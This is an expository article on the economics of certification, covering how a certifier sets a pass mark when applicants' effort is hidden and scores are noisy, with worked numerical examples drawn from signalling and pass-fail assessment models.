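# Setting a certification threshold when effort is hidden and performance is observed with noise

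## The certification problem and its basic terms

A certification problem arises when one party must approve or reject candidates based on an imperfect measurement that the candidates can influence. A professional licensing exam is a typical case. The licensing board wants to admit people who will practise competently, but it cannot observe a candidate's competence or how hard the candidate prepared. It observes only an exam score, which rises with preparation but also depends on luck, such as which questions came up, how well the candidate slept, and how strictly a marker read an essay. The board passes everyone above some mark, and candidates take that mark into account when deciding how much to prepare.

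When the board chooses a pass mark, it weighs the harm from licensing an incompetent candidate against the loss from turning away a competent one. The pass mark also affects which candidates prepare, and therefore what a given score indicates about them. An analyst has to use game theory to solve for the pass mark and the preparation together, whereas statistics would be enough if preparation were a fixed trait. Banks that lend on credit scores, universities that admit on test results and firms that hire on interviews face much the same problem.

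### The model

Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, give a compact version with two players, a certifier and an applicant (a "principal" and an "agent" in their wording). The applicant has a type, θ, a positive number that the applicant knows and the certifier does not. The certifier knows only how types are distributed in the population. The applicant chooses an effort level e, which can be zero or any positive number, and pays a cost of e/θ for it. Higher types thus find effort cheaper: a unit of effort costs type 5 a fifth of a unit of payoff and costs type 10 a tenth. The certifier then sees a score,

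s = e + ε/ρ,

where ε is random noise with an average of zero and ρ is the precision of the score. Doubling ρ halves every error.

After seeing the score, the certifier approves or rejects. Approval is worth 1 to the applicant, whatever the type, and v(θ) to the certifier, where v never falls as θ rises. Rejection gives the certifier zero and leaves the applicant with nothing to set against the cost of effort. If the certifier approves every score above a standard τ, an applicant of type θ who makes effort e can expect

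Pr(e + ε/ρ > τ) − e/θ.

The prize is 1, so an applicant of type θ would never make an effort greater than θ, because the cost would then exceed the prize.

Types for which v(θ) is at least zero are good types. The rest are bad types, meaning only that the certifier loses by approving them. The certifier can err by approving a bad type (wrongful approval) or rejecting a good one (wrongful rejection). Si and Zhou focus on the case where the average of v(θ) over all applicants is zero or less, so a certifier without a score would have no reason to approve anyone.

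The cost function e/θ can be read in two ways. Higher types may find studying less unpleasant, or an hour of study may be equally unpleasant for everyone but raise a higher type's score by more, so that the score is θ times hours plus noise. The two versions are mathematically equivalent. The model does, however, depend on ability and effort interacting. If ability simply added to the score, as in s = θ + e + ε, the most able applicants could pass without trying, and effort would no longer rise steadily with type. Si and Zhou set that case aside because it complicates the analysis, and they expect, without proving it, that the main forces in their model would still operate.

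The noise can come from the applicant, who may have a bad day, or from the examiner, who may be inattentive. The model also applies to a population of applicants, provided that the certifier can approve any number of them.

### What a score reveals

The certifier can observe neither the applicant's type nor the applicant's effort, and economists usually study these two problems separately. Type is hidden information, a fact about the applicant that the applicant cannot change, while hidden effort is a choice the applicant makes. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, treats a pure case of hidden effort, in which the owner of a venture sees its profit but not how hard the hired manager worked, and has to design a pay schedule that rewards effort. In Si and Zhou's model, the certifier cares about effort only as a clue to type, so it has to infer the likely effort from the score and then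 the likely type from the effort.

Bayes' rule is the tool for this. With two possible types, the odds after seeing a score equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability (strictly, the density) of that score from one type divided by its probability from the other. Suppose half the candidates are strong and have made an effort of 3, the other half are weak and have made none, and the noise follows the normal bell curve with ρ = 1. A score of 2 is then about 4.5 times as likely from a strong candidate as from a weak one, so it raises the chance that the candidate is strong from 50% to 82%. A score of 1.5, halfway between the two efforts, leaves the chance at 50%. If only one candidate in ten were strong, a score of 2 would raise the chance from 10% to just 33%.

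The more precise the exam, the further a score can move beliefs. In the even-odds case, a score of 2 raises the chance that the candidate is strong to only 59% when ρ = ½, but to about 99.75% when ρ = 2. Vaeth (2025) proved more generally that, for a wide family of symmetric distributions, a less precise signal leaves the average of the updated belief closer to where it started. That theorem concerns measurements centred on the unknown quantity itself, such as a scale's reading of a weight. It does not carry over directly to certification, because an exam score is centred on effort, which candidates may change when the exam becomes more precise.

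In the example, a higher score is always better news because of an assumption about the noise. Milgrom calls one observation more favourable than another if it leads to a better distribution of beliefs, whatever the observer believed beforehand. "Better" here means first-order stochastic dominance, so anyone who prefers higher values of the unknown quantity would prefer the better distribution. Milgrom shows that an observation x is more favourable than y exactly when, for any two values of that quantity, the likelihood ratio of the higher to the lower is greater at x than at y. If this holds whenever x is larger than y, the measurement has the monotone likelihood ratio property. Measurements with normal noise have this property. In the two-type example, the ratio is exp(3ρ²(s − 1.5)), which increases without limit as s rises.

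The property can fail even in simple settings. Milgrom gives the example of a manager who chooses an effort between 0 and 0.9, after which luck adds either 0 or 1 to the result with equal probability. A result of 1.0 can only come from zero effort and good luck, while a result of 0.1 can only come from an effort of 0.1, so the higher result indicates lower effort. Si and Zhou rule out such cases by requiring the noise to be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Such a density has a single hump and tails that thin out at least exponentially. They also require large strokes of bad luck to be rarer than small ones.

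A higher score is evidence of higher effort. It is also evidence of a higher type because, in equilibrium, higher types work at least as hard as lower ones, since effort is easier for them. The certifier therefore sets a pass mark, τ, approving scores above it and rejecting scores below it. If every type made the same effort, the score would carry no information about type, however precisely it measured effort.

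### Equilibrium, and where the model comes from

The solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In equilibrium, each type of applicant chooses the effort that is best for it, given the standard. The certifier approves an applicant if the expected value of v(θ), given the applicant's score, is positive, and rejects if it is negative. The certifier forms its beliefs by Bayes' rule from the efforts that applicants actually choose.

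When the certifier can observe actions directly, such equilibria come in two standard kinds, which *Signaling Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2025) defines. In a pooling equilibrium, all types choose the same action, so an observer learns nothing about type from seeing it. In a separating equilibrium, different types choose different actions, so the action reveals the type. If the certifier sees only a noisy score, it can no longer be sure of the type even in a separating equilibrium, because a low type with good luck and a high type with bad luck can get the same score.

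In economics, the idea that a costly action can reveal a hidden quality goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Spence considered an employer who can see job applicants' education but not their productivity. Applicants have a productivity of either 1 or 2, and y units of education cost the first group y and the second y/2, which is the cost function e/θ with types 1 and 2. Education does not affect productivity in this example. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units belongs to the more productive group, and pays them a wage of 2 and everyone else a wage of 1. Applicants will then choose either exactly y* or no education. The less productive choose none if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for every y* between 1 and 2, and in each case the employer's belief is correct.

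Spence's critical assumption was that the signal costs less for more productive applicants. Without it, all applicants would respond to the wage offer in the same way, and employers could not use education to tell them apart. The example also shows how wasteful signalling can be. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 increases the more productive group's costs without sorting applicants any better. If the two groups are equal in size, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone 1.5, and both groups would be better off than in any of these separating equilibria.

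Having infinitely many equilibria makes it hard for the theory to predict behaviour. The problem arises because Bayes' rule does not determine what an observer should believe after an action that no one takes. Spence describes another equilibrium in which nobody acquires any education, so the employer never sees evidence against its belief about educated applicants. Theorists have responded with "refinements", extra rules about which beliefs are reasonable after an unexpected action. A game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) lists a different remedy, which is to assume that people observe signals with noise.

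Mirman and Matthews (1983), in *Equilibrium Limit Pricing*, built the first model of this kind. In it, an established firm may set a low price to keep a rival out of its market. The rival tries to infer industry conditions from the price, but demand shifts randomly after the established firm has acted, so the price gives only statistical evidence. They found that the equilibrium can be unique and that it depends on the rival's initial beliefs. In Spence's separating equilibria, by contrast, the shares of the two groups make no difference. Jeitschko and Normann (2009), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, bring the idea back to education with the example of a student whose grade average suffers from a bad day in an exam.

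Noise removes the problem of unexpected observations if it has full support, meaning that errors of every size, positive or negative, have some chance of occurring. Any score can then follow any effort. With normal noise and ρ = 1, for example, an applicant who makes no effort still scores above 3 about once in 740 attempts. Bayes' rule divides by the overall likelihood of the score. Since this is never zero, the rule gives the certifier a definite belief after every score, and the modeller doesn't have to assume what the certifier would believe after an impossible one. Real exam marks have a minimum and a maximum, so full support is an idealisation, but Si and Zhou state that their results extend to bounded noise.

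Carlsson and Dasgupta (1997), in *Noise-proof equilibria in two-action signaling games*, turned this into a test for models without noise. They studied games in which the receiver has only two actions, as a certifier does, and kept only the equilibria that survive when a little noise is added to what the receiver sees. Often only one of a continuum of equilibria survives. However, noise does not guarantee a single equilibrium, and Si and Zhou's model can have more than one.

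### Timing, and what effort is for

Models of certification differ in when the certifier sets its standard. In Si and Zhou's main model, the certifier sees the scores and then approves whoever looks worth approving. Applicants foresee this when they choose their effort. A certifier with commitment can instead announce a standard before applicants choose their effort and keep to it after seeing the scores, even when it would then prefer to make exceptions.

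The other point is whether effort does anything besides raise the score. In Si and Zhou's model it does not, because v depends on θ alone and effort is wasted except for the information it conveys. This fits a candidate who memorises past papers fairly well, but not one who learns the correct dose of a drug while revising, because that preparation makes the candidate a better practitioner. Spence allowed that education might be productive, and added that if it were productive enough relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily and it might stop working as a signal. The two points are independent, because a board can bind itself to a pass mark, or fail to, whether its exam rewards useful study or cramming.

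### A running example

Si and Zhou illustrate their results with a numerical example. Types are spread evenly between 5 and 15, and the certifier's payoff from approving type θ is v(θ) = θ − 11, so the certifier breaks even on type 11, gains on higher types and loses on lower ones. One version of the example uses normal noise.

| Type θ | Cost of one unit of effort | Most effort that could be worth making | Certifier's payoff from approval |
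|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 5 | −6 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 8 | −3 |
| 11 | 0.091 | 11 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.077 | 13 | 2 |
| 15 | 0.067 | 15 | 4 |

Good types make up 40% of applicants and are worth 2 on average. The other 60% are worth −3 on average. The average applicant is therefore worth −1, so without a test the certifier would reject everyone and earn zero. If it could see types directly, it would approve only the good ones and earn 0.8 per applicant (40% of 2), which is the most any exam could achieve when effort doesn't change quality. The precision ρ can still vary. With standard normal noise, the score's standard deviation around an applicant's effort is 1/ρ.

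## How applicants choose effort when the standard is given

Suppose applicants expect the certifier to apply a standard τ. An applicant fails if the noise falls below τ − e, the gap between the standard and the effort, so type θ expects a payoff of

1 − F_ρ(τ − e) − e/θ,

where F_ρ(x) is the probability that the noise ε/ρ is below x.

### The marginal gain from effort

An extra unit of effort lowers the applicant's payoff by 1/θ. It raises the chance of passing at the rate f_ρ(τ − e), where f_ρ is the density of the noise, because a little more effort changes the result only if the score would otherwise have fallen just below the standard, which happens when the noise is almost exactly τ − e. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, derived the same expression for contests in which everyone who reaches a minimum performance receives an equal prize.

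Small errors are more common than large ones, so the marginal gain is highest when effort equals the standard. In the running example, with normal noise, ρ = 1 and a standard of 8, extra effort at e = 8 raises the chance of passing at a rate of 40 percentage points per unit. The rate is 0.4 points at efforts of 5 and 11, and close to zero when the applicant makes no effort.

Below the standard, each unit of effort is worth more than the one before but costs the same, so the payoff is convex (its slope keeps rising). Above the standard, each unit is worth less than the one before, so the payoff is concave. A convex stretch has its highest point at one of its ends, so no effort strictly between zero and τ can be best. Effort of exactly τ cannot be best either. If the marginal gain there exceeds 1/θ, the applicant does better by exerting more effort. If it does not, no unit of effort up to τ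 is worth its cost, because the marginal gain is largest at τ. The best choice is therefore either zero effort or an effort above the standard.

An applicant who goes above the standard stops where the marginal gain has fallen to the marginal cost:

1/θ = f_ρ(τ − e).

With symmetric noise, this equation has two solutions, equally far above and below τ. The applicant's payoff has a local minimum at the lower solution and a local maximum at the upper one, written ê. For type 12, the solutions are 6.23 and 9.77. This applicant's payoff is about zero without effort, −0.48 at an effort of 6.23, −0.17 at 8 and 0.15 at 9.77, after which it falls again. The payoff is negative at 8 because effort that just reaches the standard on average gives only an even chance of the prize, while its disutility is two-thirds of the prize's value.

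The distance ê − τ is a safety margin against bad luck. With normal noise it equals

(1/ρ)√(2 ln(ρθ/√(2π))),

which is 1.77 for type 12. Higher types buy a larger margin because effort costs them less. The formula requires 1/θ to be below ρf(0), the peak of the noise density. An applicant whose marginal cost is above that peak makes no effort at any standard, but this does not arise in the example, where even type 5 has a marginal cost of 0.20 against a peak of 0.40.

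### The threshold type

The first-order condition gives the best positive effort, but the applicant must still compare it with making no effort. With a standard of 8 and ρ = 1, an applicant who makes no effort has less than one chance in a quadrillion of passing, so effort is worthwhile if its net payoff is above zero.

| Type θ | Best effort if trying | Chance of passing | Cost of that effort | Net payoff |
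|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.66 | 0.952 | 0.966 | −0.014 |
| 11 | 9.72 | 0.957 | 0.884 | 0.074 |
| 12 | 9.77 | 0.962 | 0.814 | 0.147 |
| 15 | 9.89 | 0.971 | 0.659 | 0.311 |

Type 10 gives up, even though it would pass 95% of the time if it tried. The threshold type θ̂ is the one for which the two options are equally good:

1 − F_ρ(τ) = 1 − F_ρ(τ − ê) − ê/θ̂.

The left side is the chance of passing by luck alone, and the right side is the payoff from trying. All types have the same chance of passing at a given effort, but that effort is less of a burden for higher types, so all applicants above θ̂ try and the rest give up. Here θ̂ is about 10.15.

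Effort jumps at that point, from zero for type 10.1 to nearly 9.7 for type 10.2. Above that point, it rises only from 9.67 at type 10.15 to 9.89 at type 15, a difference of about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The scores therefore cluster around 0 and just below 10, so they clearly separate applicants who tried from those who did not but distinguish poorly among those who tried.

### Why a higher standard makes more types give up

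With a linear cost, the safety margin does not depend on τ. If the standard rises by one unit, an applicant who keeps trying exerts one more unit of effort and has the same chance of passing. For example, when the standard rises from 8 to 10, type 13 raises its effort from 9.81 to 11.81 and still passes with a probability of about 0.965.

Raising the standard by one unit lowers the payoff from trying by 1/θ. It also lowers the payoff from giving up, at the rate f_ρ(τ), because a lucky pass becomes less likely. The first loss is larger for the threshold type, which is indifferent between trying and giving up. If f_ρ(τ) were at least 1/θ̂, the first unit of effort would be worth making, and so would every later unit up to ê. That type would then strictly prefer to try. A higher standard therefore makes the threshold type prefer giving up, and θ̂ rises. Si and Zhou prove this for all standards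 of zero or more. With a standard below zero, an applicant passes more often than not without any effort, and the relation reverses because a higher standard makes a small effort worthwhile for more applicants.

In the running example with ρ = 1, the threshold type rises by slightly more than one for each unit added to the standard.

| Standard τ | Threshold type | Share of applicants who try | Effort of the threshold type if it tries | Average effort over all applicants |
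|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.87 | 91% | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 8.04 | 70% | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 10.15 | 48% | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 12.24 | 28% | 11.8 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 14.31 | 7% | 13.9 | 1.0 |

Everyone tries at standards from zero to about 3.2, and nobody does above about 12.7. Average effort is highest at a standard between 5 and 6. Lowering the standard from there lets applicants who would have tried anyway do less, and raising it makes too many others give up. *Educational Standards and Parental Investment* describes the same dilemma for a school authority whose pupils arrive with different levels of preparation. A demanding standard makes the least prepared give up, but pupils can meet a lax one with minimal effort. In *A Simple Model of Educational Standards*, Costrell likewise assumed that students choose whether to meet the standard for a credential such as a high-school diploma, and that the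 standard-setter knows this.

### When effort comes in only two levels

Some kinds of preparation come as a single lump. A candidate may have to decide whether to take a revision course, for instance, with no option of taking a third of it. Suppose effort is either 0 or ē, and the higher level costs type θ an amount c(θ) that falls as θ rises. Trying then raises the chance of passing by

F(ρτ) − F(ρ(τ − ē)),

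where F is the distribution function of the unscaled noise ε. An applicant tries if this gain is at least c(θ).

The gain is the probability that the noise falls between τ − ē and τ, where an applicant passes only with the extra effort. This interval always has length ē, and with symmetric, single-peaked noise it contains the most probability when it is centred on zero. The gain therefore peaks at τ = ē/2, where the standard is halfway between an applicant's average performance with and without the extra effort.

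Si and Zhou use a version of the example with ē = 1 and c(θ) = 8/θ. If ρ = 2, effort raises the chance of passing a standard of 0.5 by 68 percentage points, enough to motivate types above 11.7, about a third of applicants. With a standard of 0 or 1, effort raises the chance by only 48 points, less than the 53 points that even type 15 requires, so nobody tries. At 0, most applicants with a realistic chance of passing would pass without effort, and at 1, too many would fail despite their effort. Only standards between about 0.08 and 0.92 motivate anyone.

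Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Midterm Review*, found such a band in a model of an employee who either works or shirks for a period of length h. Output is normally distributed with variance h, and its mean is h if the employee works and zero otherwise. The employer pays a prize M if output reaches a bar, and working costs the employee ch. Working raises the chance of winning most when the bar is h/2, where the increase is 2Φ(√h/2) − 1, with Φ the standard normal distribution function. The employee works if M times the increase at the chosen bar is at least ch. If the prize is large enough, every bar in an interval centred on h/2 motivates the employee; otherwise, none does. The employee is just willing to work at either end of the interval, but the higher bar costs the employer less because the employer pays the prize less often.

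In the continuous model, an applicant who faces an easy standard can respond with a small effort, so lowering the standard brings in more applicants, each doing less. With only two effort levels, applicants can't choose a small effort, and an easy standard may lead no one to try. Raising the standard towards ē/2 then increases the number who try, and raising it past ē/2 reduces the number. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), which considers rewards for newcomers who "graduate" by clearing a quality bar, similarly recommends a bar that newcomers clear neither too rarely nor too often, because near either extreme extra quality barely changes their chances.

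### When each unit of effort costs more than the last

With a linear cost, the fiftieth hour of revision is no more tiresome than the first. With a convex cost, such as e²/(2θ), the marginal cost e/θ starts at zero and rises with effort. Since the first bit of effort has almost no cost and always raises the chance of passing slightly, every applicant makes some effort, and "giving up" means making a low effort instead of none.

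The first-order condition becomes ρf(ρ(τ − e)) = e/θ. As effort increases, the left side rises and then falls while the right side rises steadily, so the two sides can be equal at more than one effort level. Bertola (2024), in *Performance in Pass-Fail Assessments*, studied the case with at most two local optima, one on each side of the standard. Applicants who choose the lower effort "hope to pass" through good luck, and those who choose the higher effort "fear failing" through bad luck. The first-order condition holds at both optima, so the applicant has to compare their payoffs.

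When costs are convex, whether effort jumps depends on the noise. In Bertola's numerical illustration, the prize is 1 and the cost is e², which corresponds to type ½ in the formula above. With ρ = 2, an applicant facing a standard of 0.4 chooses an effort of about 0.4 and passes half the time. As the standard doubles to 0.8, effort falls gradually to about 0.19 and the chance of passing falls to 11%. With ρ = 4, the applicant chooses an effort of about 0.77 at a standard of 0.70 and has a 61% chance of passing, but at a standard of 0.72 effort drops to less than 0.02. For these costs, the jump disappears when ρ is below about 2.9. Convex costs therefore produce a sharp split between trying and not trying only when scores are fairly precise, whereas linear costs produce it at any precision that motivates effort at a positive standard.

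With convex costs, each further unit of effort is harder than the last, so the effort of applicants who are still trying does not keep pace with a rising standard, and their chance of passing falls. Bertola shows that, when noise is symmetric and no jump occurs, a slightly higher standard increases an applicant's effort if the chance of passing is above 50% and reduces it if the chance is below 50%. An applicant's effort is therefore greatest when the chance of passing is 50%, unless effort collapses at a lower standard.

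Drugov and colleagues reach a related result for identical contestants who all receive the same prize for passing. Effort is highest when the standard is set at the mode, the most common level of performance. Half the contestants then pass if the noise is symmetric and single-peaked, and all of them pass if the noise is so skewed that the worst possible luck is also the most common. The analysis assumes that the noise is spread out enough to make each contestant's payoff concave, which rules out the collapse in Bertola's more precise example.

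Si and Zhou simulated effort with the convex cost e²/(2θ) for the population in the running example. At high precision, applicants again split into a low-effort and a high-effort group at a threshold type. Si and Zhou kept linear costs for their main results because convex costs can produce several locally best effort levels and make the equilibrium much harder to analyse.

### When ability adds to the score

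In all the cases so far, ability and effort are complements. Effort achieves more for higher types, and they never exert less of it than lower types. Ability and effort could instead be substitutes, in which case the score is θ + e + ε/ρ and a unit of effort costs everyone the same. Here θ is an applicant's expected score without special preparation.

With a standard of 8, ρ = 1 and a cost of 0.2 per unit of effort, an applicant who tries will raise effort until the expected score is about 9.2, where the marginal gain has fallen to 0.2. This takes an effort of 4.2 for someone with θ = 5 and 1.2 for someone with θ = 8. Applicants with θ below about 4.8 make no effort because they are too far from the standard, and those above 9.2 make none because they are already likely enough to pass. As θ rises, effort jumps from zero to 4.4 at about 4.8, then declines steadily to zero at 9.2.

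This pattern is bad for a certifier who wants to learn about ability. Applicants with ability between 4.8 and 9.2 all have the same expected score, because the weaker ones make up the whole difference with effort. The certifier therefore can't use scores to tell these applicants apart.

The result is less extreme if the marginal cost of effort rises. Grant, in *The Essential Economics of Threshold-Based Incentives*, assumed normal noise and an effort cost proportional to exp(γe) − 1, where γ > 0 measures how quickly fatigue sets in. More able applicants have higher expected scores, even where they work less. As before, the weakest do nothing and effort jumps at some level of ability. Effort may keep rising with ability for a while before it falls, and the rise is steeper than the fall. The applicants who work hardest have at least an even chance of passing. Those whose ability already matches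 the standard still make what Grant calls a "precautionary" effort against bad luck. Grant concludes that a pass is a poor signal of ability, because both able people who did little and less able people who did a great deal can pass.

Izgarshev and Lukyanov (2025), in *Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty*, combined additive ability with two levels of effort. Effort again helps most when the standard lies halfway between the expected scores with and without it, but that midpoint now differs between applicants. In their model with two levels of ability, when everyone knows ability and task difficulty, the less able work on the easy task while the more able coast, and the more able work on the difficult task while the less able give up.

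## How the certifier chooses the standard after seeing scores

Once the certifier sees the scores, it can no longer influence applicants' efforts, so it approves everyone whose expected v(θ), given the score, is positive. This rule ignores incentives. According to *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011), an ideal criterion would balance incentives against the selection of good projects.

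To apply the rule, the certifier needs to know how much effort each type makes. In the calculations below, we take these effort levels as given and assume the certifier has worked them out correctly.

### Two types and normal noise

Jeitschko and Normann solved a case with two types, in which a manager decides whether to employ a worker after seeing a noisy test score. The manager earns the same amount for employing a suitable worker as for turning away an unsuitable one, and so should employ anyone who is more likely than not to be suitable. Let p be the share of suitable workers, e_H their effort and e_L the lower effort of the others. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ (which is 1/ρ), a score of s multiplies the odds that the worker is suitable by

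exp[(e_H − e_L)(s − m)/σ²],

where m is the midpoint between the two efforts. The manager is indifferent when the updated odds equal one. Taking logarithms gives the standard:

τ = (e_L + e_H)/2 − [σ²/(e_H − e_L)] ln(p/(1 − p)).

In one of Jeitschko and Normann's examples, unsuitable workers exert effort of 42.5 and suitable workers 55, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and a third of workers are suitable. The midpoint between the efforts is 48.75. The variance divided by the effort gap is 25/12.5 = 2, and the logarithm of the prior odds is ln ½ = −0.69. Subtracting the product of these two numbers from the midpoint gives a standard of 48.75 + 1.39, or about 50.1, while Jeitschko and Normann report 50.2. About 83% of suitable workers and 6% of unsuitable ones score above it.

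With even odds, the standard is at the midpoint. It is higher when suitable workers are rare and lower when they are common. In another example, two-thirds of workers are suitable and the efforts are 48 and 54. The standard is then 48.1, almost three points below the midpoint, and 49% of unsuitable workers pass. The shift is larger than before because the efforts are only 6 apart, so a score is weaker evidence of whether a worker is suitable. As the gap closes, the shift grows without limit, and eventually no realistic score would change the manager's decision.

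More noise also enlarges the shift. Suppose again that strong candidates make an effort of 3, weak ones make none, and one candidate in ten is strong. The standard is 1.68 when ρ = 2, 2.23 when ρ = 1, and 4.43 when ρ = ½. In the last case the standard is well above the strong candidates' effort, and only 24% of them pass. Vaeth studied this effect, in which noisier signals leave beliefs closer to the prior.

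A certifier usually has more at stake in one error than in the other. If approving a good applicant gains G and approving a bad one loses L, the certifier needs odds of at least L/G. The standard becomes

τ = (e_L + e_H)/2 + [σ²/(e_H − e_L)] ln[(1 − p)L/(pG)].

The standard depends on how the total loss from approving all the bad applicants compares with the total gain from approving all the good ones. In the running example, the loss is 1.8 per applicant and the gain is 0.8, so the standard would lie above the midpoint if the applicants within each group all made the same effort.

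Psychologists use the same rule in signal detection theory, where a person or an animal must decide which of two similar stimuli is present. The best cutoff depends on how common each stimulus is and on the rewards for right and wrong answers. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that people move their cutoff too little when the rewards are unequal. They come closer to the best cutoff when one stimulus is more common, but often still move too little. Animals sometimes overreact to unequal rewards. These problems are simpler than certification, where candidates can choose their effort based on the cutoff they expect.

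A single cutoff is the right rule only if a higher score is always stronger evidence that an applicant is strong, and this can fail when applicants control the noise as well as their effort. Suppose half the applicants are strong, with an effort of 3 and noise of standard deviation 1, while the weak ones make no effort and have noise of standard deviation 2. A certifier with equal stakes should then approve only scores between about 1.6 and 6.4. A score of 8 is about 45 times as likely to come from a weak applicant as from a strong one. In *Noisy Agents*, Espinosa and Ray (2018) studied agents who can add or remove noise at a cost. They found that keeping everyone above a cutoff is almost never an equilibrium, and they identified an equilibrium in which the principal keeps only agents with moderate scores. In Si and Zhou's model, every applicant faces the same noise, so the certifier can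 rely on a cutoff.

### From two types to many

With a continuum of types, the certifier has to average over everyone who could have produced a given score. Let g(θ) be the density of types in the population. An applicant of type θ who makes effort e(θ) gets a score of exactly τ with density f_ρ(τ − e(θ)). The certifier is therefore indifferent at the standard when

∫ v(θ) g(θ) f_ρ(τ − e(θ)) dθ = 0,

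where the integral runs over all types. Applicants below the threshold type θ̂ make no effort, so their density at the standard is f_ρ(τ), whatever their type. For those above it, Si and Zhou use the applicants' own first-order condition, f_ρ(τ − e) = 1/θ, whose left side is also the density of a score of exactly τ. The certifier's condition therefore becomes

f_ρ(τ) ∫_{θ<θ̂} v(θ)g(θ) dθ + ∫_{θ≥θ̂} v(θ)g(θ)/θ dθ = 0.

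If the certifier lowers the standard slightly while efforts stay fixed, the first term is the loss from approving more applicants who did not try, and the second is the net gain from approving more who did.

Because of the factor 1/θ, weaker types make up a larger share of applicants who score at the standard than of all applicants who try. Their safety margins are smaller, so their scores fall near the standard more often. With ρ = 0.4 in the running example, type 9 aims 2.1 above the standard and type 15 aims 3.3 above it, so type 9 is 15/9, or about 1.67, times as likely to score exactly at the standard.

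Suppose that all types above 9 prepare. Bad types make up a third of this group but 39% of those who score exactly at the standard. The average member at the standard is worth 0.75 to the certifier, compared with 1 for the group as a whole. A certifier who judged borderline candidates by the average quality of everyone who prepared would therefore be too lenient.

The condition puts the standard at 4.88 in this case. Of the applicants with that score, 84% made an effort and are worth 0.75 on average. The other 16% made no effort but had good luck, and are worth −4 on average. The gain from certifying the first group offsets the loss from certifying the second.

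The exact weight 1/θ comes from the linear cost of effort. With the convex cost e²/(2θ), the weight is e/θ instead.

If effort can only be 0 or ē, the first-order condition does not apply. Everyone who tries makes the same effort and has the same chance of a borderline score, so weaker types are no more common among borderline scorers who tried than among everyone who tried. The standard then follows the two-type formula, with efforts of 0 and ē and with the total loss from non-triers and the total gain from triers inside the logarithm. In the binary example with ē = 1 and ρ = 2, the standard is about 0.71 when the threshold is 11.7.

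### Why the standard is U-shaped in the threshold type

To see how the standard depends on who tries, Si and Zhou define the ratio

R(θ̂) = [∫_{θ≥θ̂} v(θ)g(θ)/θ dθ] / [∫_{θ<θ̂} v(θ)g(θ) dθ].

The certifier's condition is then f_ρ(τ) = −R(θ̂). The denominator is negative because applicants who do not try are a loss on average, so −R is positive whenever the weighted total for those who try is positive. With normal noise, the solution is

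τ = (1/ρ)√(2 ln[ρ/(−R(θ̂)√(2π))]).

The optimal standard is lower when −R is larger. The table gives the values for the running example with ρ = 0.4. Gains and losses are per applicant in the whole population, and the gain includes the weights 1/θ.

| Threshold type | Weighted gain from those who try | Loss from those who do not | −R | Standard τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0085 | 1.35 | 0.0063 | 6.35 |
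| 9 | 0.0381 | 1.60 | 0.0238 | 4.88 |
| 10 | 0.0540 | 1.75 | 0.0309 | 4.53 |
| 11 | 0.0588 | 1.80 | 0.0327 | 4.45 |
| 12 | 0.0545 | 1.75 | 0.0312 | 4.52 |
| 13 | 0.0426 | 1.60 | 0.0266 | 4.73 |
| 14 | 0.0241 | 1.35 | 0.0179 | 5.23 |

The standard is lowest when the threshold type is 11, the type on which the certifier breaks even. At that point all the good types try and none of the bad ones do.

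When the threshold rises from 9 to 10, types between 9 and 10 give up. Type 9's score density at the standard of 4.88 is 1/9, or 0.111, when it tries, but only 0.024 when it gives up, because it then needs luck to score that high. These bad types therefore become much rarer among borderline applicants, who are now worth approving on average. The certifier lowers the standard until the extra passes by lucky applicants who made no effort offset this gain.

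The types that give up also add to the loss from non-triers, which pushes the standard the other way, but less strongly. As the threshold rises from 9 to 11, the loss grows by about 13% and the weighted gain by 54%.

When the threshold is above 11, the applicants who give up are good types. As it rises from 12 to 13, fewer applicants with borderline scores are worth approving, while the many who don't try can still get such scores by luck. The certifier therefore gains less from leniency and raises the standard.

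Both arms follow from one derivative. When the threshold rises slightly at a fixed standard, the left side of the certifier's condition changes at the rate

v(θ̂)g(θ̂)[f_ρ(τ) − 1/θ̂].

Si and Zhou prove that the term in square brackets is negative wherever the condition holds, provided the average applicant is not worth approving. A type that gives up therefore always becomes rarer at the standard. Whether this helps the certifier depends only on the sign of v(θ̂), which changes at the break-even type.

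The same inequality rules out a second solution, in which the standard is negative. Symmetric noise has the same density at −τ as at τ, so a negative standard also satisfies the certifier's condition. Under a negative standard, however, the marginal gain from effort is highest at zero effort and falls from there, so for the threshold type, the density at zero effort would have to equal 1/θ̂. The certifier's condition implies a smaller density, so the two requirements cannot both hold.

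The U is shallow in the middle. As the threshold goes from 9 to 13, the standard varies by at most 0.43, although the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5. The density of normal noise falls quickly in this region, so a small change in the standard greatly changes how many non-triers pass.

At the left end, the standard rises without limit as the threshold falls towards about 7.78, which Si and Zhou call θ†. At that threshold, the gain from those who try, weighted by 1/θ, reaches zero. The weighting matters a great deal here, since without it the limit would be 7. Suppose types above 7.5 tried. They would be worth 0.25 each on average, so a certifier that had to approve all or none of them would approve them all. But those scoring at the standard would be a loss on average, even before counting applicants who reached it by luck without trying. Raising the standard would not fix this, because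 applicants who still tried would keep the same safety margins.

### The standard that applicants prepared for

Si and Zhou point out that the U-shaped curve is not quite a best response in the usual sense. A best response takes efforts as fixed, whereas the weights 1/θ assume that applicants prepared for the standard the certifier later applies.

Suppose that ρ = 0.4 and applicants expect a standard of 6. Those with types above about 10.2 then try, with efforts between 8.5 and 9.3. After seeing the scores, the certifier can infer that an applicant who scored 5.5 probably tried and had bad luck, and it does best to approve everyone who scored above about 5.1. Applicants who foresee this would not expect a standard of 6.

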